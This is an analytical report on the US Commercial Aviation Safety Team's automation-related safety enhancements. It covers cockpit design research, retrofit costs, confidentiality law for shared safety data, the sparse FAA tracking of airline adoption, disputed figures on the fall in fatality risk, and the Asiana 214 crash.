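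SE 207 returned to the earlier idea of an alert for a mode that conflicts with the aircraft's energy, but as a research topic. SKYbrary's *SE207* describes systems that predict the aircraft's energy or the configuration of the automation if the crew carries on as before, and warn the crew of problems. Such a system might have warned the West Caribbean crew as soon as they engaged altitude hold with too little speed, well before the stall warning. NASA researchers have developed prediction systems of this kind, described in *CAST Safety Enhancement Research on Airplane State Awareness and Prediction Technologies*.

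Etherington, Kramer and colleagues at NASA's Langley center worked on unreliable airspeed, in which the crew cannot trust the airspeed their instruments show. The industry had already responded with training, checklists and automatic detection in new designs. The researchers developed a new systems display and a simplified checklist to help crews reconfigure the aircraft faster after a failure.

In a further project, under SE 210, Mumaw and colleagues studied how manufacturers and regulators could tell whether a cockpit keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is doing. They worked out how each factor CAST had identified had contributed to the accidents, then proposed changes to the displays, with flight scenarios and measurements for testing each change. In a companion report, they listed 40 issues to consider when evaluating a cockpit and compared them with the FAA's certification rules,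 which did not cover some of them. The FAA had newer guidance on awareness and attention, but no consistent way of applying it.

CAST had judged the alerts ineffective in all 18 events. In *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, Mumaw, Haworth and Feary (2019) examined how well the alerts had worked in 28 events and described five steps that should lead from an alert to a recovery. Judging a design by these steps is better than asking only whether the alert sounded, because the crew also has to understand the alert and respond correctly.

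Most of this research produced prototypes and ways of testing cockpits. These are useful to manufacturers designing new aircraft, but they give airlines nothing to install and do not show that crews would lose awareness less often in everyday flying.

### Why design changes take longer

New design standards take much longer to have an effect than new airline policies, which an airline can issue within months for every crew to use. The standards affect only aircraft that manufacturers have yet to develop, and airlines then need many more years to replace their fleets. CAST's scores for SE-34, like those for SE-32, imply that about a fifth of the fleet would have the new features by 2020, 17 years after the plan.

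Adding a feature to existing aircraft is faster, but the cost per aircraft depends on how many share the same design. For the second action of SE 192, CAST estimated that developing and certifying an alert would cost $100,000 to $500,000 per model, with an average of $300,000, and that installation would take up to eight hours per aircraft. The average works out to $600 per aircraft if airlines operate 500 of a model, but $15,000 if only 20 are left, and airlines may retire those 20 before the alert prevents an accident. Both amounts are small compared with the $1 billion that CAST estimated for a crash with no survivors, so cost alone does not explain the delay.

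Differences between models are a bigger obstacle. About a fifth of the fleet that the advisory group surveyed had conventional instruments and only minimal alerting. A manufacturer might have to add a warning lamp and wiring for an audible alert to these aircraft, while newer ones might need only software. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Airspeed Alerting Task* (2022) describes existing systems separately by manufacturer and model. Cessna's business jets alone have five entries, partly because they use different makes of electronics.

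Each version also needs testing to prevent false alarms. Manufacturers tested existing alerts during turns, with different flap settings, and in a go-around with one engine out, and they filtered the data so that turbulence would not trigger them. Some alerts are inactive above 2,500 feet, where designers expect other protections to help. An alert with that limit would not have helped the West Caribbean crew at 33,000 feet.

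Manufacturers also had reason to be cautious because, as the 2003 team warned, a fixed list of display features could make it harder to design the cockpit as a whole. The concern is fair, since crews in many of the accidents already had more information than they could use. But it is a less convincing reason to leave a known gap, such as a missing low airspeed alert, in an existing cockpit.

### Whether pilots carried the burden

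Critics of voluntary programs can argue that they leave pilots to make up for faults in the equipment. CAST's figures give this some support. At full implementation, SE-34 scores 8.2. If the scores can simply be added, SE-34 and SE-32 together total 13.6, close to the score for the training in SE-31. CAST therefore expected better design to be worth about as much as training in the long run, but it gave the design measures no credit for 2007, so a team with a ten-year goal had good reason to begin with training.

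The commitments after the second study are harder to defend on those grounds. Airlines had to revise courses and train all their pilots by fixed dates, while for most existing aircraft manufacturers had to finish a study. Even SE 192, a design measure, names airlines as the main implementers of both actions. CAST expected it to cost $750,000 plus development, which would bring the total to less than $4 million for ten models. Its estimate for SE 194, the review of standard procedures, was $18.7 million. (These figures leave out what manufacturers spend on safety features in new aircraft.)

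The advisory group also preferred that any FAA rule requiring low airspeed alerts on existing aircraft apply to airlines, and saw no need to make manufacturers develop the modification. It did not want a rule without better evidence that the alerts worked and an analysis of costs and benefits. In August 2014 the FAA replied that the studies the group had been waiting for were complete and asked it to meet again, but the agency had not begun to write a rule.

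Manufacturers can answer that they contributed most through new aircraft. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits flight envelope protection, which stops an aircraft from exceeding limits such as maximum bank, with a 90 percent reduction in loss-of-control incidents compared with the previous generation of jets. This is the company's own comparison, and newer aircraft differ in other ways too, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction. Airbus also offers improvements from its A350 for eligible A320-family, A330 and A380 aircraft, including an autopilot and autothrust that are less likely to disconnect suddenly. If the 90 percent figure is even roughly right, building protections into new aircraft was the slowest remedy but also one of the most effective, which makes the weak commitments on older aircraft more serious.

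Airlines share the responsibility, because they decide what to buy. In the survey for the FAA, the manufacturer reported that a visual and aural low airspeed alert was available for the newer 737s as an option or later addition, but that only about 400 of 3,700 had it. On the other 3,300, it was still up to the pilots to notice a loss of speed before the stall warning. The advisory group seems to have counted all 3,700 among the 45 percent of the fleet with such alerts. Leaving out the unmodified 737s and another 330 unmodified 747s lowers the share to about 30 percent.

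## Why do airlines take part, and how is adoption tracked?

Airlines take part in CAST because a crash harms the whole industry, they get a say in the remedies, and federal law keeps the safety information they share out of public view. The public cannot find out how many airlines carry out the measures, and the FAA has only partial figures. It asked every Part 121 carrier to report on its adoption of certain measures, but only 20 had replied by 2017.

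### What airlines gain by taking part

An airline pays for its own safety training, but its competitors also benefit, because passengers frightened by a crash may avoid all airlines. The measures are cheap for the industry as a whole. For example, the $18.7 million review of standard procedures in SE 194 would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one $1 billion crash by about two percentage points.

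An individual carrier may weigh the measure differently. Much of the $1 billion is the value the government puts on the lives lost, which the airline would not pay in full. A small carrier may also fly for decades without a fatal accident, whether or not it adopts the measure. A trade association therefore has a stronger reason to approve a measure than some of its members have to carry it out.

Taking part also gives airlines influence. Their staff help judge which remedies are feasible, and each carrier can adapt the agreed measures to its own manuals and aircraft. A rule would leave less room for this, which gives airlines a reason to cooperate, but only if they expect the FAA to write one. As of August 2014, the agency had not begun a rule on low airspeed alerts for existing aircraft, and CAST's second action on those alerts later missed its deadline.

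Pilots' unions have to agree because much of the data comes from their members. A pilot who fears punishment will not report a mistake, and a union can oppose a program that records every flight. The unions and the companies have agreed on the need for protection. When the FAA proposed a rule on recorded flight data in 2000, three pilots' groups and the trade associations of the airlines and manufacturers filed a joint comment.

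Legal protection is the best documented of these incentives, because companies and unions have openly made their participation depend on it. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop collecting flight data voluntarily unless the agency wrote protection from enforcement into its rules. When the FAA proposed in 2004 to keep information about the adoption of CAST measures confidential, an industry commenter warned that otherwise "some carriers may choose not to participate in CAST" (Federal Register, 2005). Those who wanted protection had reason to exaggerate the risk of withdrawal, but the programs were voluntary, so airlines could legally have left.

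### How the law protects shared information

Five provisions protect this information. Some prevent disclosure to the public, while one prevents the FAA from using the information to punish anyone.

| Provision | Year | Effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 40123 | 1996 | Bars the FAA from disclosing voluntary safety information | The FAA must first find that disclosure would discourage reporting |
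| 14 CFR Part 193 | 2001 | Sets the procedure for granting that protection | Does not cover the same facts from another source, or limit enforcement |
| 14 CFR 13.401 | 2001 | Bars enforcement based on recorded flight data | Criminal or deliberate acts; programs without FAA approval |
| FAA order on CAST | 2005 | Applies Part 193 to information on the adoption of CAST measures | The FAA may release summaries that identify nobody |
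| 49 U.S.C. 44735 | 2012 | Bars public disclosure of material from several named programs | Does not cover information that identifies nobody |

Congress passed the first of these laws in October 1996, four months before the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security reported. The commission agreed with the idea because it thought the people who operate the system were best placed to identify its problems but would not tell the FAA unless it could protect what they said, according to the FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2001). Congress did not intend the FAA to ignore the information when making rules, and a House report on the bill said it was expected to be useful in developing "safety policies and regulations".

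Under Part 193, the FAA must issue an order for each program before the law protects its information. The eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* lists five findings the FAA must make to support the order: people provide the information voluntarily, the information concerns safety or security, disclosing it would likely discourage people from providing it, it helps the FAA do its job, and withholding it is consistent with that job.

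The FAA issued such an order for CAST on 26 January 2005, and it took effect on 2 February. The order protects information about whether an airline, crew member or manufacturer has adopted a measure, how far, by what method and with what results. It also protects reports and databases that draw on this information, and the protection never expires. The FAA may use the information to explain why it wants to change a rule. It may also share the information with CAST's members "to encourage more complete and timely implementation", so the order allows pressure from other airlines.

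Suppose an airline tells its FAA inspector that it has not adopted the automation policy from SE-30. Under Part 193, the FAA will not release that answer to a journalist who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. If a passenger's family subpoenas the answer after a crash, the FAA will consult the airline and release it only if both agree or a court orders the release. But if the inspector learns the same thing by reading the airline's manual on a routine visit, Part 193 does not apply, because the information came from another source.

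The inspector cannot punish the airline for declining a voluntary measure. But if the airline's answer also reveals a violation of a binding training rule, Part 193 gives no immunity. According to the copy of the regulation on the FAA's CAST page, *SE010*, Part 193 does not determine how far the agency may use the information for enforcement, so any limit has to come from another rule.

Under rule 13.401, the FAA may not use recorded flight data from an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance program against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The agency first proposed to rule out only punitive action and still allow remedial action, but Congress had called for broader protection, and the final rule dropped the distinction.

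In return, the airline must get the FAA's approval for a plan that describes how it will collect the data and correct problems, send the agency summary statistics, and tell it about each correction. If the airline ignores a problem that the data show, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and data collected after that lose the protection. The airline keeps the records of individual flights, so the FAA depends on the airline to notice what went wrong on a particular flight.

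The 2012 law covers airline employees' safety reports, recorded flight data, cockpit observations, safety management system records, and analyses based on any of these, including those from ASIAS. The FAA does not have to make a separate finding for each program. The list in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code does not mention CAST measures, so the 2005 order still matters. But the newer law probably also protects an airline's record of why it adopted or declined a measure, if the airline keeps that record in its safety management system and gives it to the FAA.

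In May 2024, Congress extended the 1996 law's ban on disclosure to any third party that receives the information from the FAA (U.S. Code, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*). Congress also gave the FAA 180 days to review and update Part 193. In June 2026, Part 193's section on sharing information still had a procedure for other agencies but none for third parties.

### What "completed" means

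CAST can list a measure as completed without knowing that every airline has carried it out. The plan assigns actions to named organizations, and the measure is complete when CAST accepts that they have taken those actions. For SE-30, the airlines' trade association distributed the report, which gave carriers a model policy but did not itself change their manuals.

CAST can learn about adoption from trade associations, FAA inspectors and questionnaires. For the upset training in SE-31, it asked the airlines' trade association to track adoption. The association knows whom to ask and can encourage members that fall behind, but it is reporting on the companies that pay its dues, and a count of its members leaves out other carriers. CAST closed the training action in SE 199 based on feedback that may not have covered every airline either.

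Inspectors visit every carrier, whether or not it is a member. They can encourage an airline to adopt a measure and pass on what they learn under the 2005 order. Their checks of safety management systems show whether an airline has considered a risk CAST identified, but the airline may have chosen a different remedy, or none. The checks therefore do not produce a count of airlines that have adopted SE-30.

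In its 2005 order, the FAA wrote that CAST's success now depended on understanding how far members had implemented the measures and how well the measures worked. It expected airlines that had joined voluntarily to report this voluntarily too. In 2011, it gave notice that it wanted to ask the airlines directly.

### The FAA's questionnaires

The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancement Questionnaires* (2014) describes a plan to send 20 questionnaires to all 81 Part 121 carriers through an online system that 79 of them already used every day. Each questionnaire would take about 40 minutes. CAST had identified about 76 measures by then, so even full replies would have covered only part of its program, although some measures were not for airlines.

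The FAA kept the replies confidential and planned to give CAST only totals that did not identify any airline. But the local FAA office that oversaw an airline could see that airline's answers. A compliance director might reasonably hesitate to tell FAA inspectors that the airline had not followed a recommendation, even one without legal force.

The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancement Questionnaires*, a statement updated in 2017, shows that the agency had issued only six of the planned 20 questionnaires. Since the program began, 20 carriers in total had replied, and 65 were then operating. The FAA mentioned this only in its paperwork estimate, as a reason to be confident that the burden would not exceed the estimate.

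Twenty of 65 carriers is 31 percent, but some of the 20 may have stopped flying, since the number of carriers had fallen by 16 in three years. The FAA also did not say how many of the six questionnaires each carrier had returned. If all 20 returned all six, the agency had 120 of a possible 390 replies. But a few large airlines operate most US flights, so 20 carriers could account for most passengers. Without the carriers' names or sizes, the 31 percent figure is a poor guide to how many flights the measures covered.

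Airlines that did not answer the questionnaires probably saw nothing to gain. A carrier that pools flight data through ASIAS can learn about hazards other carriers have met, but filling in a questionnaire mainly helps CAST evaluate itself. Some carriers may also have had little adoption to report. The effort involved does not explain the lack of responses, since the FAA estimated that answering all six questionnaires would take four hours of a compliance director's time and cost an airline about $316.

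The FAA wrote that no other organization tracked implementation of CAST's measures and that, without the questionnaires, it and CAST would be "unable to determine" how far airlines had implemented them. CAST's measurement group, JIMDAT, does follow milestones, so the FAA presumably meant that nobody else tracked implementation airline by airline. The admission is still serious because CAST's predictions depend on adoption.

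In March 2020 the FAA asked to renew the program. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) lists 61 carriers, and the FAA expected six replies a year from each. Answering was still voluntary, and the notice does not include the number of carriers that had replied since 2017. The FAA had said in 2014 and 2017 that it would not publish the results. It also did not list the measures covered by the six questionnaires, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever asked about SE-30.

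### What auditors found at nine airlines

The best independent evidence is *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, an audit report that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published on 7 January 2016. Two senior members of the House transportation committee had asked for the audit after accidents including the Asiana crash in San Francisco. They wanted to know how well the FAA oversaw pilots' training in using and monitoring automation.

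The auditors picked nine of the 81 carriers at random, including United, Alaska and US Airways as well as much smaller companies such as Kalitta Charters II. They interviewed managers at all nine about automation, manual flying and monitoring, and also interviewed pilots at eight. The nine carriers had 24 plans for training pilots new to an aircraft type in a full simulator. The auditors obtained 19 and left out the other five, which were not comparable with other carriers' programs.

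Only five of the 19 plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine carriers taught monitoring in their crew resource management courses, but the auditors thought this was no substitute for specific training because the courses give little guidance on how to manage attention between competing tasks. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts.

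The nine carriers' policies on manual flying varied. Two discouraged it under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Senior managers at that carrier said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the carriers' initial simulator programs specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand, and only two carriers analyzed data on how often their pilots used the autopilot.

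Counting adopted policies can mislead, as the carrier with the "low-threat" policy shows. In January 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying, and the auditors thought the carrier's policy appeared to reflect it. The carrier could have truthfully reported on a questionnaire that it had a policy on manual flying, even though its pilots got almost no practice. The FAA had not checked whether its alert had led to more manual flying at any airline.

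The auditors did not look for SE-30 by name, so their results do not measure its adoption. But their findings overlap with its model policy, which asks airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions permit and to give both pilots monitoring duties. Seven years after CAST published the model, carriers still disagreed about encouraging hand flying, and most of the training plans did not mention monitoring duties for both pilots.

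The audit may miss some monitoring training, because an instructor may teach it even if the plan doesn't mention it. The airlines also still had several years to complete the training in SE 199. Nine carriers are too few for precise estimates. If two of nine discourage manual flying, the share among all carriers could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. But the auditors chose their sample at random and read the documents themselves, so the result is more reliable than a questionnaire that airlines can ignore.

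The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop ways to measure how well pilots monitor, and standards for deciding whether they get enough training in manual flying. The FAA refused to base training on such measurements and instead offered guidance on monitoring duties, which it published in January 2017. It accepted the second recommendation but said its 2013 training rule already covered this. The auditors were not satisfied with either answer and left both recommendations open.

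### Whether confidentiality is worth the cost

The case for secrecy is strongest for reports of mistakes, because a pilot who misread a mode may be the only person who knows and can keep quiet. After the pilots' groups and airlines got the protection they wanted for flight data, ASIAS grew to cover nearly all US airline operations. Protection may not be the only reason, but it seems unlikely that so many airlines would have shared their data if newspapers could print it.

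The same secrecy is harder to justify for an airline's adoption of a measure. Having an automation policy is a management decision, and the FAA can find out whether an airline has one without anyone having to admit a mistake. In 2004 the industry argued that others might use the information for purposes other than safety. In a lawsuit, for example, lawyers could argue that the airline knew of a recommended measure and declined it. If that risk made airlines refuse to discuss measures they might reject, CAST would lose some of the frank advice it needs.

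Publishing totals would avoid most of that risk, and the law already allows it. The 2005 order lets the FAA release summaries that do not identify airlines, and the 2012 law exempts such information from its ban. CAST published a table of the automation policies of 17 unnamed carriers in its report on SE-30. The FAA could announce, for example, that 40 of 61 carriers had adopted a measure without naming any of them. Finer detail would need more care, because a figure for an aircraft type that only one airline flies would identify that airline.

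Totals from the existing questionnaires would be of little use because so few carriers replied. They might also overstate adoption, since airlines that have adopted a measure have more reason to answer. A promise of confidentiality did not get most airlines to reply, so to get reliable numbers, the FAA would probably have to require answers or send auditors to a random sample of carriers, as the Office of Inspector General did.

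Confidentiality also makes the program hard to judge from outside. Passengers, journalists and other governments can see what CAST asked for and whether it closed the measure, but they cannot check which airlines did the work.

### The move into the U.S. Aviation Safety Team

CAST now works within the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which coordinates it with the teams for private flying and helicopters. The new body grew out of the executive board of ASIAS and has one chair from industry and one from government, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). The Drone Safety Team announced in March 2026 that it had joined too, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*.

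The reorganization changes how CAST gets its work. Companies and others submit possible hazards to a central database, the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry. The U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST) checks whether a hazard is real and affects more than one organization, then assigns it to the right team to find a remedy. This is meant to address risks sooner and keep teams from working separately on the same problem. USAST states in its FAQ that the teams will continue to produce voluntary measures.

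The registry could also improve the tracking of adoption, because members are to use it to follow each remedy after introducing it. The U.S. Aviation Safety Team says each measure has deadlines, responsible parties and ways to measure success, and that ASIAS data show its effect. However, CAST's plans already had most of these features, and the registry cannot count airlines that do not report.

On 1 August 2025 the FAA proposed an order to protect the information that the new body receives. Like the 2005 order, it would cover whether and how an airline has adopted a measure, with no time limit. It would also cover information from much earlier stages of the work, including hazard titles in the registry, submitters' names, and meeting agendas and minutes. Most material about a hazard would stay confidential until the U.S. Aviation Safety Team had confirmed the hazard and approved its release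 as part of a safety campaign.

The FAA argued that early reports may be incomplete or unreliable, and companies would hesitate to report a hazard if the public could see the report before anyone had checked it. The proposal excludes reports that involve possible crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supported the protection in its comments.

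The argument about unreliable early reports is reasonable for hazards but not for adoption, because an airline does not need months of analysis to know whether it has changed its manual. The proposal would still allow the FAA to release totals, but it omits the 2005 clause that lets the agency share adoption information with members to encourage slower airlines. Members could still receive information if they had a safety need for it.

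In January 2026, the FAA also announced a single office to manage safety risks across the agency, combining work that five separate branches had done (FAA, 2026). The announcement does not mention CAST or the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, and it includes no plan to count how many airlines have adopted their measures.

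## Did the safety enhancements make flying safer?

US airlines became much safer during CAST's first decade, and CAST probably contributed to the improvement. The published figures do not show how much of it came from the safety enhancements. The automation measures can explain very little of it, because the final report on SE-30, with its model automation policy, dates from August 2008, when the decade was almost over.

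### The 83 percent figure

According to the FAA, fatality risk on US airlines, which expresses deaths as the equivalent number of full planeloads, fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The agency credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The reference entry *CAST Safety Enhancements* attributes the whole fall to the enhancements and says it was complete by 2007. A government that wants to copy CAST would draw very different conclusions from the two accounts.

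The 83 percent figure must come from averages over several years or from a model, because a simple comparison of 2008 with 1998 would have shown a fall of close to 100 percent. AeroSafety World (2008) reported in November that no one aboard a US airliner had died since a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. The FAA does not give the years, flights or planeloads behind the figure.

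Two other official figures describe roughly the same success.

| Reduction | Period | Measure | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 percent | To September 2007 | CAST's estimate of the fatality risk its plan removed | The CAST plan |
| 83 percent | 1998 to 2008 | Fatality risk | CAST with new aircraft, rules and other activities, or the enhancements alone |
| 95 percent | About 1998 to 2018 | Deaths per 100 million passengers | The FAA's changing approach to oversight, including CAST |

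Matthews explains in AeroSafety World that CAST's measurement group, JIMDAT, calculated the 73 percent figure by applying its estimates of each measure's effect to the accidents of 1987–2000, assuming the 2007 level of implementation. The number of crashes in 2007 did not affect the figure, but Matthews wrote that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent".

CAST based its financial case on the same kind of model. JIMDAT estimated that accidents cost the industry an average of $90 per flight and that the plan would reduce this to $32. That would save more than $670 million a year, against a total cost of $540 million over 13 years. In a later presentation, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (2016) put the saving at about $852 million a year. If the experts overestimated how well the measures work, both savings estimates are too high.

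Taken at face value, the two percentages suggest that something besides CAST also reduced the risk. The model predicted that 27 percent of the original risk would remain, but only 17 percent did, more than a third less. New aircraft, rules outside CAST's plan or luck could account for the difference. So could different baselines, since CAST first measured its progress from the accidents of 1987–96, while the FAA based the national goal on the average for 1994–96.

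The choice of starting years matters because CAST began after an unusually bad period. The 841 deaths between July 1994 and January 1997 make up almost half of the 1,756 that GAO counted for 1988–97, though the period covers about a quarter of that decade. The following years would probably have been better even if nobody had done anything. This is less of a problem for a ten-year baseline than for a three-year one.

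### What would have happened without CAST

The accident record before CAST is some evidence that the program made flying safer. GAO found that the fatal accident rate of large US airlines fell from 26 per million departures in 1959 to one or fewer after jets arrived, then stayed fairly steady for three decades. The steep fall after 1998 looks like a break from that pattern.

Deaths per passenger worldwide show no such break. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. MIT News gives the figures for three of them, from research by Arnold Barnett, a professor of management at MIT:

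| Decade | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide | Fall in risk from previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 52 percent |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 66 percent |

Without CAST, US fatality risk might have halved between 1998 and 2008, in line with the rest of the world. It fell by 83 percent, which left 17 percent of the original risk instead of 50, or about two-thirds less. That difference is a rough upper limit on CAST's contribution, because it also includes the effects of new American rules and any luck. The comparison is also inexact because it mixes deaths per boarding with planeloads of people killed per flight, and averages for whole decades with a change between two dates.

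Other countries are not a clean comparison group either. Barnett's *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* singles out China for exceptionally strong safety achievements in 2008–17 and reports no deaths in the eastern members of the European Union. But China had committed to 27 CAST enhancements by 2007, according to AeroSafety World, and had written many of the team's recommendations into its regulations. CAST may therefore have helped lower the worldwide figures, and if so, subtracting the world trend understates its effect. The European authorities also took part in CAST, but they had binding rules of their own, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

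Terrain warning equipment is the best example of a measure that clearly worked but that CAST cannot claim as its own. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and alerts the crew before a collision. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever flown into terrain under control. The FAA lists the equipment among the technologies that have virtually eliminated such accidents on US passenger flights.

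Airlines had started to install the enhanced version before CAST existed. According to the manufacturer, as cited by GAO, more than 4,000 aircraft received it between March 1996 and December 1999, and its alerts enabled pilots to avoid a crash in 14 cases. CAST's team on controlled flight into terrain recommended the equipment, but its final report came out in June 2000, three months after the FAA had made the equipment compulsory. CAST may have sped up installation, but attributing the whole benefit to the CAST plan in a model means including aircraft that would have had the equipment anyway.

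But terrain warning equipment cannot explain most of the 83 percent fall in risk. Controlled flight into terrain killed 339 people on larger US aircraft in 1988–97, or 19 percent of all deaths in GAO's count. Loss of control killed 530, or 30 percent. Even if the warnings had prevented every crash into terrain, risk could not have fallen that far unless other kinds of accident had also become much rarer.

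CAST has a stronger claim to credit for a later improvement. Pilots' reports and flight data in ASIAS showed that the terrain equipment sometimes gave alerts when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots had begun to take the alerts less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what triggered the false alerts, and CAST adopted two enhancements to reduce them. The FAA says that reports of such alerts then fell, though it gives no numbers. Because the enhancements were aimed specifically at these alerts, the connection is more convincing than the one between CAST's work and a fall in deaths from all causes.

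### What outside reviewers concluded

GAO's June 2000 review came too early to judge results, but it set out what CAST would need to claim them. GAO thought the program had chosen the right problems and could be expected to lower the accident rate. It also calculated that even eliminating all six problems on the commercial agenda would fall just short of the 80 percent goal, because they accounted for 79 percent of fatal accidents.

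CAST's own teams took on 43 of the 85 fatal accidents in 1988–97, or 51 percent. Those 43 had caused 66 percent of the deaths. The teams referred another 24, involving commuter aircraft with nine or fewer seats, to the private-flying group. Most of these had happened in Alaska, where pilots flew into mountains in bad weather. A further 12 accidents had each killed one person on the ground, typically an airport worker struck by a propeller or nose gear. GAO noted that preventing those 12 would lower the accident rate faster than preventing all crashes of larger aircraft into terrain, but would save far fewer lives. It agreed with CAST's decision to concentrate on the kinds of crash that kill many people.

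GAO was more critical of how the measures were evaluated. It warned that several years without a certain type of accident do not prove the problem is solved, and that no one can tell which measures worked when a team introduces many at once. It recommended counting precursors, events that usually come before an accident but mostly end safely.

Only the team on engine failures had done this properly. Engines that threw out debris had caused two fatal accidents in ten years, but they caused serious damage or worse about 1.5 times a year. The team wanted more thorough inspections to halve the rate of these events from 0.9 to 0.45 per 10 million departures by 2007. It also planned to count cracks in engine disks, which inspectors expected to find about once in 25,000 inspections. GAO estimated that two to five years might pass before anyone could judge the results, even with such a direct link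 between remedy and hazard. Mode confusion is harder to measure because inspectors cannot find it by examining parts.

More than 20 years later, CAST had the flight data that GAO had wanted it to use. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reviewed CAST and ASIAS together and called their role in immediate safety management "invaluable". The reviewers had two main reservations. CAST and ASIAS mainly watch for known problems by flagging exceedances, which are recorded values beyond a preset limit, so they may not be the best place to look for unknown or rare hazards. Participation is also restricted, so the programs miss outsiders' insights. The reviewers suggested rotating the experts and consulting outsiders who know the latest methods of data analysis.

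Exceedances are poorly suited to finding mode confusion. The Airbus that missed its crossing restriction in the SE-30 study may not have exceeded any limit on speed or rate of descent before its crew noticed. It was too high only relative to its clearance, which the flight recorder does not contain. The reviewers listed information about how flight control software functions among the gaps in the available data. An analyst would need that information to study how the automation contributed to such incidents.

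The National Academies explain in the preface that Congress had asked for the review after two US-made aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019. Both were Boeing 737 MAXs, on which a new automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down. Data from older aircraft could not have revealed a problem with that function. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the second of six planned reports, examines future kinds of aircraft and operations. It advises the FAA to develop new ways to certify novel designs and to improve how it collects and analyzes data, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Not Suited to Transformative Changes’*.

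### How much the automation measures contributed

Automation policy cannot have played a large role in the 83 percent, given the dates of its three main measures. SE-30 came too late, and CAST had expected no benefit by 2007 from SE-32, which covered autopilot design. Only the training in SE-31 had a deadline early enough to affect the decade's accidents, and it dealt mostly with recovery from upsets and stalls.

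Pilots were also making fewer errors before the safety enhancements. Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, examined 558 investigation reports on US airline mishaps between 1983 and 2002. The overall mishap rate stayed about the same, but the share involving pilot error fell from 42 percent in 1983–87 to 25 percent in 1998–2002, so mishaps involving pilot error became about 40 percent less frequent. Any later decline could be a continuation of this trend, and simply comparing the years before and after SE-30 could therefore overstate the policy's effect.

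*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the most thorough study of cockpit automation after SE-30. CAST had set up the working group jointly with PARC, a committee that advises the FAA on rules for modern navigation and flight operations. The group's co-chairs came from the FAA, the Air Line Pilots Association and the airlines' trade association. Its members included staff of Boeing, Airbus and several airlines, as well as university researchers who had spent years studying how pilots lose track of automation. The group's wider study had led the SE-30 team to limit itself to mode confusion.

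The group drew on accident and major incident reports, ASRS reports, interviews with manufacturers and operators, and Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The LOSA data added information that the SE-30 study lacked, because that study covered only flights on which something had gone wrong. An observer can see a pilot select the wrong mode and correct it a few seconds later, an error that might never be reported to ASRS.

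The group sorted errors and other problems into categories and calculated how often each appeared in the different sources. The categories included mode selection errors, mistakes in programming the flight management system, failures to cross-check, missed callouts and pilots being "out of the control loop". The group also looked at which problems often occurred together, such as failures to cross-check and other crew errors. Several of these categories match practices in the SE-30 policy.

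The group made 29 findings and 18 recommendations on equipment design, pilots' training and qualifications, airspace procedures, and the collection of safety data. It judged that the design of cockpit systems, training in their use, and their everyday use had improved greatly since the FAA's Human Factors Team reported on the same subject in 1996, and that the systems had contributed significantly to aviation's safety record. One of its themes is that pilots reduce risk by dealing with malfunctions and other surprises, which a count of their errors leaves out.

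The findings are a good guide to what still needed attention five years after SE-30, but they cannot show whether SE-30 worked. The group could not compare airlines that had adopted the policy with those that had not because, as the FAA acknowledged the following year, nobody knew which airlines had adopted it.

Shares of accidents can also be misleading. Suppose mode errors contribute to three out of ten accidents in one period and two out of five in the next. Accidents with mode errors have become rarer, but their share has risen from 30 to 40 percent because other causes have declined faster. An airline industry that had solved its problems with terrain and weather could therefore appear to have a growing automation problem. Measuring the trend would require the number of flights as well as the number of errors. The LOSA data come closest to providing this, since each observation is one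 flight. A second study using the same categories could show whether crews had improved.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, two months before the working group reported, Asiana Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected a mode he expected to help the aircraft descend. Because the crew had set a higher altitude for a possible go-around, the autopilot began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

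That action put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled airspeed. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. They expected the autothrottle to maintain the approach speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell more than 30 knots below that before they tried to abort the landing. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

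The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to monitor airspeed. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. The crew missed a change of mode and misunderstood what the mode would do, which is the kind of mode confusion SE-30 was meant to prevent.

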